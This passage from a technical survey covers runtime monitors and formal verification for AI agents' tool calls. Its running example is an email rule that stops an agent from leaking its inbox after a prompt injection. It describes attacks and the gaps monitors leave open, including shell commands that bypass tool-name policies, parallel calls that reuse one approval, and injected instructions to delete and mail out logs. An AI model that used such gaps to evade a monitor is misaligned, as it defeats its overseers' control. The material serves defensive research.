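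Reading the inbox would raise the label on the agent's context, much as `read_mail` moves the email automaton from Clean to Sensitive. However, none of the eleven actions represents an approval, which would have to lower the label. Sistla and colleagues left out actions that lower labels because their policy didn't need them, but they expect such actions to be easy to add.

Lean has checked four properties for every policy and every suitable set of labels:

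- Adding a rule that allows an action can't override a local rule that denies it.
- No other rule can bypass a policy that the author has marked as required.
- The order in which the author lists the rules makes no difference.
- A refused action leaves the state unchanged.

The proof of run-time soundness depended on the last property. But all four properties hold even for a policy that permits everything, so they don't show that any particular secret is safe. Tether uses the same Lean definition as both the specification and the running monitor, so it has no second definition of the policy language to compare with the evaluator.

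The researchers therefore proved seven further statements about the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that data initially labeled Secret never enter the agent's context, provided the context contained nothing Secret at the start. Another is that Secret data never reach a machine outside the local network. These results hold for traces of any length. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them.

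The statement about outside machines is stronger than one about labels alone, because it follows the data through the actions separately from the labels. If Tether's rules failed to pass a file's label on to its copy, the data could reach an outside server while still labeled Public. The proof should then fail, whereas a statement about labels alone could miss the error.

All of these proofs start from the abstract actions. No proof shows that Tether infers the right actions from the system calls, which it could get wrong because Linux offers many ways to copy a file. The researchers tested this step by generating random data flows, turning each one into a shell script, and comparing the monitor's verdict on the script with its verdict on the intended actions. These tests, along with trials using an adversarial agent, uncovered mistakes that the researchers fixed, but they can't rule out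 others.

Tether over-approximates where it can't reconstruct the data flow. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This causes false alarms. For instance, a text search across the whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, even if the agent never sees their contents.

For the main evaluation, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. They kept only runs whose actions Tether can model. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 benign runs (4.7%). In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, so some users might welcome the refusal.

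The researchers also replayed the runs with auto mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands. Auto mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the benign runs. When it received Tether's policy as text, it blocked fewer benign runs (3.5%) but caught slightly fewer attacks (89.2%). The test setup favours Tether, since the researchers selected runs that Tether can model and refined its policy on benchmark traces. They left out attacks that depend on meaning, such as a malicious change to a program that the agent is allowed to edit. They also left out runs that used databases or background processes, although Tether can block those channels entirely.

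### Permissions that an agent can use up

Some permissions allow only a fixed number of calls, and extending one can block a legitimate task as well as permit new damage. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give an example in which the first permission allows an agent to delete object B once and the second allows it to delete object A once. The agent can therefore delete A and then B. If the company extends the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses up that permission, because the monitor always counts a call against the first permission that fits. The agent can then no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time using the second permission.

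Agenra's monitor stores labels for data, the earlier values that each value came from, the calls it has admitted, addresses found through designated lookups, and a counter for each permission. Guards can restrict an argument to a list or range of values and can require that it came from a particular tool. A person can approve one exact call, and the approval applies only to the stored text that the person saw. If the agent produces identical text again, it needs a new approval.

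One of the theorems concerns a search for violations. The search starts from an initial state $s_0$ and explores all sequences of up to $k$ steps, where a step is an admitted call or an action by the reviewer. If the search finishes and returns the set of states $R$, then

$$s \in R \iff s \text{ is reachable from } s_0 \text{ in at most } k \text{ steps}.$$

Shivakumar and colleagues call the search sound because every state it returns is reachable, so it raises no false alarms about the model. They call it complete because it returns every reachable state within the bound. Completeness makes a clean result trustworthy, and it corresponds to the soundness of the static check in Theorem 3.

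As with any bounded check, finding no violations doesn't rule them out in longer runs. Unlike the product search, Agenra's search keeps the full history and merges nothing, so the computation it needs grows quickly with $k$.

The theorem also applies only to the finite model that the application's developer supplies, which lists the possible calls, tool results and reviewer actions. If the company directory can return an address that the model omits, the search doesn't cover what happens next. Within the model, the search calls the same Lean functions as the running monitor, which rules out mistakes in copying the monitor's logic into a separate checker. A second analyzer translates part of the logic into formulas for an SMT solver, but much of the proof that the formulas match that logic exists only on paper.

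The search also looks for at least one useful way to finish the task. If it finds neither that nor a violation, it reports the outcome as vacuous, so a policy that blocks every message doesn't count as a success.

Another theorem covers changes to permissions, for workflows of any length. If the new permissions can match every successful charge under the old ones, and the counters under the two sets of permissions stay suitably related, then every workflow that used to work still works. The theorem assumes that calls run one at a time and that tools give the same results under both sets. The researchers wrote 51 permission changes to test the checks built on this theorem. The checks certified all 21 changes that preserved every workflow and none of the 30 that broke at least one.

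A policy that preserves a workflow isn't necessarily safe. In one example, an agent may send a report to Alice once. Raising the limit to two passes the check because the agent can still do everything it could before, but it also permits a second approved message.

The same example shows how hard it can be to write the right policy. One version allowed any public text to go to Alice, not just the report with its private fields removed. A stricter version required the text to come from the tool that removes those fields, but an agent could still pass unrelated text from an attacker through that tool. Only a third version, which added a rule on the tool's input, prevented this. The theorems about the engine apply to all three versions.

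The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates the policies, passes calls to Lean and invokes the tools. A model can also differ from the real program. Dyad, an open-source app builder, had raised its agent's free-message quota from five to ten, and Agenra certified the change. The researchers then ran Dyad's own quota functions and found that Dyad gives the quota back if a message fails and resets it after a certain time. Agenra's model does neither, so the certificate applies only to successful messages within a single period.

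### Any action that the model could return

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) represents the language model in the verified program as a method without a body. The method returns a value of type `Action`, and Dafny assumes nothing else about it, so Dafny must prove the program's properties for every action the method could return. This technique is called havoc semantics. Theorem 1 does the same implicitly by covering every sequence of proposed calls.

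Their policy is a condition on each step of the agent framework. It can refer to the states before and after the step, the model's action and the resulting event. A refused action produces an event with no outside effect. The theorem assumes that an abstract state machine satisfies its own policy for every sequence of actions, and that the framework's concrete state machine refines the abstract one. Refinement is a simulation, as in Theorem 3, but it also requires the abstract policy to imply the concrete one at every matched step. Under these assumptions, every step of the concrete machine satisfies its policy, whatever the model returns.

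The researchers applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework in which developers build agents as graphs of steps. The agent may read files only in a workspace folder, call only tools on a list and take only a limited number of steps. Only the step limit depends on earlier events. The other two rules apply to each call in isolation, so they couldn't stop the inbox attack. The theorem permits policies that refer to the state, so someone could write the email rule in this form. However, the proof for PocketFlow wouldn't automatically cover that rule, whereas *LEANGUARD*'s theorem already covers any rule in its language.

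The evaluation consists of four runs on two example agents, and it measures whether the proofs succeed, not how agents behave under attack. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny verified each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

A model that sees the code might write a specification that just describes what the code already does, so in the normal setup the step that writes the safety properties has no access to the code. The researchers also tried giving it access, which exposed a different problem. One agent had effects that matched no field in the specification template. The model left the unused field empty, which made the rule about that field trivially true, just as "every recorded read is inside the workspace" is true of a program that never records a read. The specification passed all three automatic quality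 checks, and Dafny accepted the proof.

Dafny compiles the verified code to Python, and a small piece of unverified code passes the model's actions to it. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their theorem concerns the state machine in Dafny, not the running Python program. They also assume complete mediation, so the theorem doesn't cover a tool that writes to the disk directly. The guarantee is also weak if the interface includes a general shell, because the theorem then covers whether the agent may use the shell but not what its commands do. Tether's tracing addresses this problem, though without a proof that the tracing is complete.

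### Four claims behind the word "verified"

A developer who calls an agent monitor verified could mean several things. For the email rule, the possible claims are:

- **One policy is correct.** The email policy permits no trace in which the agent reads mail and then writes to an outside address without approval.
- **The engine is correct for every policy.** Whatever rules an author writes, the monitor makes the decisions that those rules prescribe.
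- **A search is exhaustive up to a bound.** No sequence of up to, say, five steps in a given finite model leads to an unapproved message.
- **The deployed program matches the model.** The software that runs today receives every call, records the right events and behaves like the verified definitions.

None of these claims implies the others. A correct engine will still enforce a table in which someone wrote Sensitive instead of Error, and a correct email policy doesn't help if the adapter records an outside message as `send_internal`.

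None of the four systems has policy authors write a table of named states like the one for email. Guardians, an open-source implementation of Meijer's proposal, does use such tables, with transitions keyed by tool name and explicit error states. A theorem about this kind of engine should cover every table an author could write, with any number of states and with guards. A theorem for a single live state could cover "never call this tool", but not the email rule, because `send_external` has different results in Sensitive and Approved.

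The table compares the four systems on these claims. "PocketFlow" stands for the version that Moon and Varshney verified.

| Claim | *LEANGUARD* | Tether | Agenra | PocketFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy is correct | proved for basic properties of the DTap template | seven statements proved for the test policy | delivery rule for the report task, checked up to a bound | three rules proved |
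| The engine is correct for every policy | proved against a separate definition of the policy language | four general properties proved | proved for parts, such as the check on an argument's origin | not claimed; the proof is for one policy |
| A search is exhaustive up to a bound | not claimed | not claimed | proved for a supplied finite model | not claimed; the proof covers runs of any length |
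| The deployed program matches the model | adapter and consent records assumed correct | inference of actions tested, not proved | Python code assumed correct; example runs replayed | compiler and connecting code assumed correct; compiled program tested |

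## Running the monitor between the agent and its tools

None of these proofs covers the connecting code, which has to intercept the agent's calls, turn them into events and keep the automaton's state up to date.

### One call from proposal to result

Suppose the email automaton is in Approved, its register $x$ holds `orders@caterer.example`, and the agent proposes a message to `Caterer <orders@CATERER.example>`. The monitor handles the call in seven steps:

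1. It intercepts the call before the mail tool runs.
2. It normalizes the arguments. Here it removes the display name, converts the domain to lower case and collects every address in the To, CC and BCC fields.
3. It evaluates the guards on trusted values, namely the normalized recipient and the address in its own register.
4. It decides. The addresses match, so the next state is Sensitive and the call may run.
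5. It stores the new state and empties $x$.
6. It runs the mail tool with the normalized arguments.
7. It records the call, the decision and the result. If the result counts as an event, the automaton moves again.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) summarizes this as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing, in which a refused call leaves the stored state unchanged.

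The tool must receive exactly the arguments that the monitor checked. If a call contains two `to` fields, and the monitor reads the first while the mail tool reads the last, a message to a stranger can pass the check. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore forwards only the arguments it has checked. It takes a tool's destination from the tool's registration, so the model can't change the monitor's decision by writing a different destination or a reassuring label into the call.

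### Where the monitor has to sit

Complete mediation depends on where these steps happen. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026) is the only connection between the model and a server that provides the tools. It runs as a separate process, so the agent can't edit its rules. The monitor covers every tool behind the server, but not tools that the agent reaches another way. Keeping the mail account's password on the monitor's side also helps, because other programs then can't send from that account.

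*Stop Means Stop* (2026) compares several ways to make agents use the monitor. Developers can wrap each tool in a function that calls the monitor first, but the policy doesn't cover any tool they forget to wrap. A program that searches the code for unwrapped calls finds some of these mistakes, but it misses calls determined at run time and calls inside other companies' software. The operating system can force all network traffic through the monitor even when developers forget to wrap a tool, but shared files and local communication between processes still need separate rules.

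A monitor's coverage is easy to overestimate. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026) claimed that its monitor covered all 123 paths from an agent to the system. The author withdrew the claim after a recount found 59 paths, 43 of which the monitor covered.

A general shell tool weakens any policy written over tool names. In Sensitive, the monitor refuses `send_email` to a stranger, but the agent can call `run_shell` with a command that uploads the inbox to a website. Reading the command doesn't help much, because a string like `python3 report.py` doesn't show what the script does, and the agent may have written the script a minute earlier. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) points out that a check before the call has only the command string, while a sandbox controls which files and network connections the command can use.

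The policy author could treat every shell command as a possible outside message, which would block most shell use once the agent has read mail. Running the shell without network access is less restrictive. Another option is to monitor what the command does, as Tether does by inferring actions from system calls. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor at the boundary where data enter and leave the agent's isolated environment, so coverage doesn't depend on which tool the agent uses. But a monitor there has less information about what a transfer is for, and *Kairos* acknowledges that it can only approximate where data came from.

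*AgentBouncer* (2026) also checks system calls. It decides some requests using a fixed profile and the rest using a language model. The system reuses each decision for the rest of the run and can extend permission for one file to a whole directory. Reusing decisions this way would be unsafe for the email rule, because a connection that is harmless in the Clean state can leak the inbox in the Sensitive state. The monitor should reuse a decision only in the automaton state for which it made that decision.

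### Two messages on one approval

Models can propose several calls at once. Suppose the automaton is in Approved and the agent proposes two messages, A and B, to the caterer. If the harness handles them in parallel, this can happen:

| Time | Step | Stored state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | monitor checks A and permits it | Approved |
| 2 | monitor checks B and permits it | Approved |
| 3 | monitor stores the new state for A | Sensitive |
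| 4 | monitor stores the new state for B | Sensitive |
| 5 | mail tool sends both | Sensitive |

One approval has covered two messages, although each check was correct for the state it read. *Token Budgets* (2026) reproduces this kind of race with three sub-agents that share a budget of 60 units and spend 23 each. All three passed the check before any had spent anything, so together they spent 69. They overspent in all 30 runs, but never when a lock and a reservation were added before each call.

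A lock also fixes the email monitor if it makes the check and the update atomic, meaning no other call can come between them. The first message then moves the automaton to Sensitive before the monitor checks the second, which it refuses. The lock doesn't have to cover sending, so permitted calls can still run in parallel.

Running calls to the same tool one after another, as *Agentao* does, isn't a substitute if the calls have already passed their checks. Calls that only read data need protection too. Although the survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes parallel reading as relatively safe, `read_mail` changes the automaton's state and can cancel an approval.

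Parallel calls can also finish in a different order than the monitor checked them in. Suppose an agent may delete a folder only after backing it up, and it proposes both calls together. If the automaton moves to "backed up" when the backup starts, the deletion may finish before the backup does. It is safer to count an event that loosens the policy only once it has succeeded, and an event that tightens the policy as soon as it starts. The backup then counts when it succeeds, while `read_mail` and the use of an approval count when they start.

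### Failed sends, retries and restarts

If the monitor counts the approval as used when the call starts and the mail server is down, the agent loses its approval without sending anything. But the monitor can't return the approval after every error. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) note in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that a response can time out after the tool has already made its change. If the monitor returns the approval then, the agent can send a second message.

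| When the approval counts as used | Send certainly failed | Outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|
| before the send, with no refund | approval lost | no second message |
| after confirmed success | approval kept | second message possible |
| reserved before, settled after | approval returned | no second message |

Shivakumar and colleagues use the first design in Agenra, so a permission is used up before the tool runs, even if the tool then fails. The design in the middle row also needs a lock during the whole send, or the race returns. *Agent libOS* (2026) uses reservations for its resource budgets. It releases a reservation if it is certain that the operation never started. If the outcome is ambiguous and it has no better measurement, it counts the maximum against the budget.

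The email automaton can represent a reservation with an extra live state, Sending. An outside message moves the automaton from Approved to Sending, where it permits no other outside message. If the send succeeds or its outcome is unknown, the automaton moves to Sensitive. If the send definitely failed, it returns to Approved with the same address in $x$. If the agent reads mail while the automaton is in Sending, the automaton moves straight to Sensitive, so a failure reported later can't restore an approval that the new mail has cancelled.

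Retries are safer if each approved call has its own identifier. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an exact retry returns the stored receipt of the first attempt, and the monitor denies a retry with the same identifier but different content.

The monitor also needs to survive a crash between the update and the send. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) gives each use of an approval three stages: issued, prepared and committed. The monitor saves "prepared" to permanent storage before it calls the tool, because its own records and the outside tool usually can't change in one atomic step. It saves "committed" only after the tool returns a receipt with a matching key. After a crash, a prepared use stays prepared or becomes committed, but never becomes available again. This requires a tool that returns such receipts, and an ordinary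 mail server may not.

If the monitor restarts in the Clean state while the conversation still contains the inbox, the agent can write to anyone, so Sensitive is the safer default when the saved state is missing. Restoring an earlier version of the agent causes a similar problem. *Atomix* (2026) notes that this restores the agent's memory but doesn't undo an email it has sent. The harness therefore mustn't restore the automaton along with the agent, because that could let the agent reuse an approval.

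Finally, a person may withdraw an approval while a call is in progress. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested a withdrawal that arrived between the check and the write. A lock made the withdrawal wait until the write was complete. Without the lock, the system wrote the data after the withdrawal had taken effect. Policy changes also need a definite order relative to tool calls. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026), tool calls and rule updates go through a single record, so each call comes entirely before or entirely after an update.

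### Several agents sharing one policy

Suppose one agent reads the inbox and passes a summary to a helper agent. If the helper has its own automaton and that automaton is in the Clean state, the helper can send the summary to a stranger. To prevent this, the two agents should share one automaton, or the helper should start in Sensitive without an approval. The helper should not copy the Approved state from the first agent, because a single approval would then count twice.

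Budgets are easier to divide. In *Concordat* (2026), an agent that delegates work transfers part of its allowance to the helper. An early version accepted negative transfers, which let an agent increase its own allowance.

When agents share state, one agent's wait for human approval can slow the others down. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a transfer awaiting approval alongside 16 unrelated transfers and one competing transfer that used the same policy state. Pausing everything preserved the pending approval, but none of the unrelated transfers finished before the person decided. When the monitor paused nothing and rechecked the transfer after the decision, all 16 finished, but the competing transfer invalidated the approval. Holding or reserving only the affected state preserved the approval and let all 16 finish. For the email rule, this means locking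 one session's automaton instead of the whole mail system.

### What to do with a forbidden call

Ending the run is the simplest response, but it leaves work half done. It also lets an attacker stop the agent by injecting an instruction to make a forbidden call.

Explaining a refusal can help the agent recover. *Soteria*'s agents, for example, look for another step in their plan. *Agentao* returns each refused call as a tool result with an instruction not to try the same action by other means. The model may ignore this instruction, so the monitor still has to check later calls. Explanations can also reveal confidential information. If the reason given is that a recipient is on a confidential list of takeover targets, an injected instruction can make the agent try one company after another to find out which are on the list.

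Asking a person takes longer, and the situation can change in the meantime. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the complete call and lets the agent continue with other work. If the person approves, the system runs the saved call with its original arguments. The email rule therefore needs the register that stores the approved text as well as the one for the recipient. *The Claws in Plain Sight* ties each confirmation to a digest, a short code computed from the entire call, so changing any argument invalidates the confirmation.

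The monitor should also recheck the guards when the approval arrives. Zheng and colleagues describe a data snapshot that an agent tries to promote to official use. An audit note changes the version number but leaves the snapshot eligible, while a failed validation makes it ineligible. Rechecking the relevant facts blocks the promotion only after the failed validation, whereas rejecting every changed version would also block it after the audit note.

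The monitor can also substitute another action, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message. It then has to notify the agent of the change, or the agent may report that the message was sent. *Kairos* makes the same point about actions that a monitor holds back and later refuses.

### Edit automata

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied what a monitor gains from being able to drop or add actions. They treat the monitor as a machine that reads a program's intended actions and outputs a possibly different sequence. A truncation automaton, like Schneider's, can only pass an action on or halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop an action and continue. An insertion automaton can add actions or halt the program, but can't drop an action and continue. An edit automaton can do all of these.

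A suppression automaton has a function $\omega(a, q)$ that returns $+$ if the automaton outputs action $a$ in state $q$ and $-$ if it drops the action. An insertion automaton has a function $\gamma(a, q) = (\tau, q')$. The automaton outputs the sequence $\tau$, moves to state $q'$ and then processes $a$ again.

Even with these powers, the monitor can enforce only safety properties if every sequence of actions is possible and it must output each action of a compliant trace before it processes the next. It has to pass on the beginning of a compliant trace unchanged, and the program may stop there. Schneider's monitors are limited to safety properties for the same reason.

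The additional powers help if different sequences count as equivalent. In one example, users must log in with authentication, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one is equivalent to the authenticated login alone. A suppression automaton drops the unauthenticated login. If the user authenticates later, the resulting sequence is equivalent to the original, and if not, no forbidden login has happened. Truncation can't enforce this policy because halting at the unauthenticated login would also stop users who were about to authenticate.

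In another example, passengers on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. When someone boards without having shown a ticket, an insertion automaton adds the action of showing it to the driver before the boarding. Suppression can't enforce this rule because the passenger might still show a ticket after boarding, so dropping the boarding would change a compliant trip. Insertion can't enforce the login rule because two authenticated logins aren't equivalent to one.

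A monitor can also enforce more policies when some sequences are known to be impossible. If every program in a system closes its files before it exits, even a truncation automaton can enforce "every opened file is eventually closed" by letting the program open the file. For an agent, checking the workflow graph can provide this kind of knowledge.

An edit automaton can also enforce Ray's rule about payments and confirmations by holding each payment until its confirmation comes. But if the agent needs the payment's reference number to confirm it, the agent will wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues note that interactive programs often need an action's result before they can continue, so delays change their behaviour. A monitor also can't insert an action it has no means of producing. For example, it can ask the user to approve an email, but it can't supply the approval itself.

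A monitor that holds actions back also needs memory, possibly an unlimited amount. According to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the properties that finite automata can recognize. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) reports from earlier work that soundness and transparency do not specify how a monitor should change a forbidden trace. For example, a monitor that redirected every forbidden message to the user's manager could satisfy both requirements if the policy permits internal mail.

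### AgentSpec's rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give policy authors a choice of responses in a small rule language. Each rule has a trigger, conditions and one or more responses. This rule asks the user before the agent transfers money to anyone outside the family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The other responses are `stop`, which ends the run, `invoke_action`, which performs a predefined action, and `llm_self_examine`, which reports the violation to the model and asks it for a corrective action. The conditions are Python functions. The language has no named states, so a condition for the email rule would have to search the earlier steps for an unused approval. AgentSpec connects to the agent framework LangChain at three points: before an action, after its result and at the end of the task.

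The researchers tested hand-written rules in three settings. For coding agents, they used 25 categories of risky requests with 30 cases each. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The rules flagged 91% when two categories were excluded because the agent's programs didn't contain the requested bug. The researchers acted as the user and let 58 of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless.

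For a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. Without the rules, the robot completed 79% of the hazardous tasks in the category for breaking and dropping objects. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules in place. In the third setting, a simulated car obeyed the traffic rules in all eight scenarios. Checking the rules' conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average.

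The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the same benchmarks, so the results are little evidence of how well the rules handle risks that nobody has described. Rules written by the language model o1 caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One of o1's rules for the robot banned all pouring, which also stopped the robot from watering plants.

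### Stopping before the last step

AgentSpec and the email monitor usually intervene only when the agent makes a call that would break the rule. This is enough if the monitor can block that call, but it is too late if the harm comes from something the monitor can't control, such as a tool's result or a car that can no longer brake in time.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that estimates this danger in advance. It reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". These facts form an abstract state. From recorded runs, ProbGuard learns a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each next state from the current one. For household tasks, the estimate is

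$$\hat P(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i},$$

where $n_{ij}$ counts the observed moves from $s_i$ to $s_j$, $n_i$ counts all observed moves from $s_i$, and $k_i$ is the number of moves that are possible in principle. Adding 1 gives possible moves a positive probability even if they never occurred in the recordings. ProbGuard then calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if it is below a threshold $\theta$.

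Suppose an email agent is in Sensitive and no monitor is blocking its actions. In this invented example, at each step it has a 10% chance of sending an unapproved message, a 30% chance of finishing safely and a 60% chance of staying in Sensitive. The probability $p$ of an eventual violation satisfies $p = 0.1 + 0.6p$, so $p = 0.25$ and the agent has a 75% chance of staying safe. A monitor with $\theta = 0.7$ would let the agent continue, while one with $\theta = 0.9$ would intervene as soon as the agent had read its mail.

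The household tests used GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either ended the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt:

| Response | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| end the run | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| end the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| end the run | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| end the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

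The strictest setting kept the unsafe rate low but also stopped most of the useful work. Warnings allowed much more of that work, though the agent could ignore them.

ProbGuard also warned of violations in a driving simulator. At $\theta = 0.7$, it warned up to 38.7 seconds ahead but also raised false alarms in all the safe test scenarios. At $\theta = 0.3$ it raised no false alarms, but the warnings came only 0.01 to 15.8 seconds ahead, and the shortest would be useless to a driver.

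Given enough recorded runs, the method statistically guarantees that the estimated probability is close to the true one. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the driving models needed 185 to 1,016 runs and the household models 530 to about 100,000. The researchers deliberately used only 30 runs per scenario, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models they tested.

The guarantee also assumes that the next abstract state depends only on the current one. For the email agent, this assumption fails if the state records that the agent has read mail but not whether the mail contained an injected instruction. The chain then assigns the same risk to a normal inbox and an attacked one. Replacing the language model can also make the estimates wrong, because they reflect the old model's behavior.

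### Choosing permitted actions when outcomes are uncertain

Baheri and Wei avoid the dependence on habits in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (October 2026). They estimate how the environment responds to a call and assume the worst about which permitted call the agent will choose. Their method makes four main assumptions:

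- The abstract state and the call determine the probabilities of the next state. The rest of the conversation adds no information about it.
- An unsafe state is permanent.
- The agent can always stop safely by handing control to a person.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever model makes the call.

Someone must also list every state a call could lead to, but need not give the probabilities. If the list omits a possible outcome, the guarantee no longer holds.

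The first assumption is weaker than ProbGuard's because it allows an injected instruction to influence which call the agent chooses, as long as the instruction doesn't change what that call does.

Let $D(s)$ be the permitted calls in state $s$, and let $C_{s,a}$ be the set of outcome probabilities that are consistent with the recordings of call $a$ in that state. The highest possible risk within $k$ calls is

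$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\ \max_{q \in C_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\, \bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

The risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after a safe stop. In all other states, $\bar V_0 = 0$. For a call with $m \geq 2$ possible outcomes and $n$ observations, $C_{s,a}$ contains all probabilities whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \ln \frac{(2^m - 2)R}{\delta}},$$

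where $R$ is the number of state and call pairs and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 4,000 observations, two outcomes, 96 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is about 0.064, so each estimated probability could be off by about 0.03. If a call has too few observations, the method allows any probabilities over the listed outcomes.

The algorithm starts by permitting everything and removes permissions until the highest possible risk from the starting state is within a chosen budget. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the recordings, the bound holds for every agent restricted to the remaining calls. On a small grid where Baheri and Wei could calculate the true risk, the bound was 7.2% and the true worst case was 0.9%.

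Another test of the method used a simulated file system and 4,000 recorded runs of an agent that never did anything dangerous. A method that treated the observed frequencies as exact reported zero risk, but an adversary could always cause harm. The new method stopped the adversary by forbidding 4.2% of state-call pairs. A simpler rule that forbade every pair seen fewer than ten times was also safe, but it forbade 80.2% of them.

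The next test used a scripted agent and six configurations of small Qwen2.5 language models, with 150 runs each. In 39 of each agent's runs, a file contained instructions to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the monitor, the share of runs that ended in harm ranged from 0% to 84.7%, depending on the agent. With the monitor, none of the 1,050 runs ended in harm. For any single agent, having no harmful runs in 150 shows with 95% confidence only that its rate of harm with the monitor is at most 2%.

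When the agent proposed a forbidden call, the monitor refused it and prompted the agent again, ending the run on the fourth refusal in a row. With one 3-billion-parameter model, this raised task success from 3.3% to 38.7%. The model kept trying to change permissions before getting confirmation, and after a refusal it went back to get it. Ending the run at the first forbidden call would have prevented this recovery.

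Baheri and Wei also tested whether earlier states helped predict the next one. They found no sign of this in the file system. When they removed the fact "has confirmation" from the abstract state, the test detected a dependence in four of the seven cases with enough data. But the test can miss a dependence on states before the previous one.

Even a small dependence on history can matter. If the outcome probabilities for the same state and call differ by up to $\eta$ between histories, the risk bound over $T$ calls can rise by $T\eta/2$. The largest difference measured in the complete file-system model was 0.08, which chance alone could produce. If the difference were real, it could add 0.4 to the bound over ten calls, eight times the risk budget of 0.05.

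## Testing a policy on recorded and live agent runs

Even when every theorem about a monitor holds, the monitor can enforce a rule that nobody wants or block so many calls that the agent never finishes its work. Finding these problems requires comparing the monitor's verdicts with what people wanted and observing what agents do after a refusal.

The test that takes the fewest resources replays recorded runs through the monitor without running an agent. Xiao and colleagues use the same automaton for replay and live enforcement. They prove that if the rule is a safety property and its assumption about the agent's surroundings holds for the whole trace, replay reports a violation exactly when the live monitor would have found one at some step. Replay can also find failures that a live monitor can't block, such as a refund request still unanswered when the session ends. But it can't show how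 the agent would have reacted to a refusal, so measuring task success requires live runs.

### Four measures

Testers need at least four numbers: the share of violations the monitor misses, the share of compliant calls it blocks, the share of tasks the agent completes, and the delay per call.

The share of violations a monitor misses depends on how testers define a violation. If they define violations by the monitor's own rules, as in the tests of *Soteria*, a sound monitor misses none. To learn whether the rules are right, testers need labels from another source, such as people who read the runs or a benchmark that records whether the attacker succeeded.

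Even a low rate of wrongly blocked calls can affect a much larger share of sessions. If a monitor blocks one in 1,000 compliant calls and each session has 20 calls, about 2% of sessions contain a wrongly blocked call.

Small error rates also add up over many sessions. If a monitor wrongly blocks 1% of 10,000 compliant sessions, it stops 100 of them. If ten further sessions contain an attack and the monitor blocks them all, the security team has 110 alarms to read, and only 10 concern an attack.

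A test without any violations can also look more reassuring than it is. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violation in 300 independent runs is $(1 - p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

After 300 runs without a violation, the upper limit on the true violation rate is still about 1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 sessions would contain about 100 violations. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a violation.

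The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred small variations of one injected instruction are much weaker evidence than three hundred independent runs. An attacker will also look for cases the testers didn't think of.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues replayed runs from three public collections. Their AgentDojo data consisted of 6,680 GPT-4o runs with an injection, 1,931 of which ended in a successful attack, and 123 benign runs. STAC contains 483 attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful one. R-Judge contains 571 agent records labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

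The study used five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one kind of action: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. The first rule is

$$\mathsf{G}\ \forall a.\ \big(\text{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \text{ONCE}(\text{approved}(a))\big).$$

A script turned tool calls into events by looking for keywords in the tools' names. In one STAC attack, the agent calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The script ignored the first two calls and recorded the third as an approval and the fourth as a destructive action, so the rule raised no alarm. The email rule wouldn't count the agent's own call as an approval.

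Four monitors checked the STAC events: MonPoly, an established monitor for temporal rules with data; VeriMon, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof; DejaVu, which uses a different algorithm; and the researchers' own program. All four raised alarms on the same 347 attacks (71.8%). This agreement is good evidence that they evaluate the formula correctly. It doesn't show that the formula or the keyword script is correct, because all four received the same formula and events.

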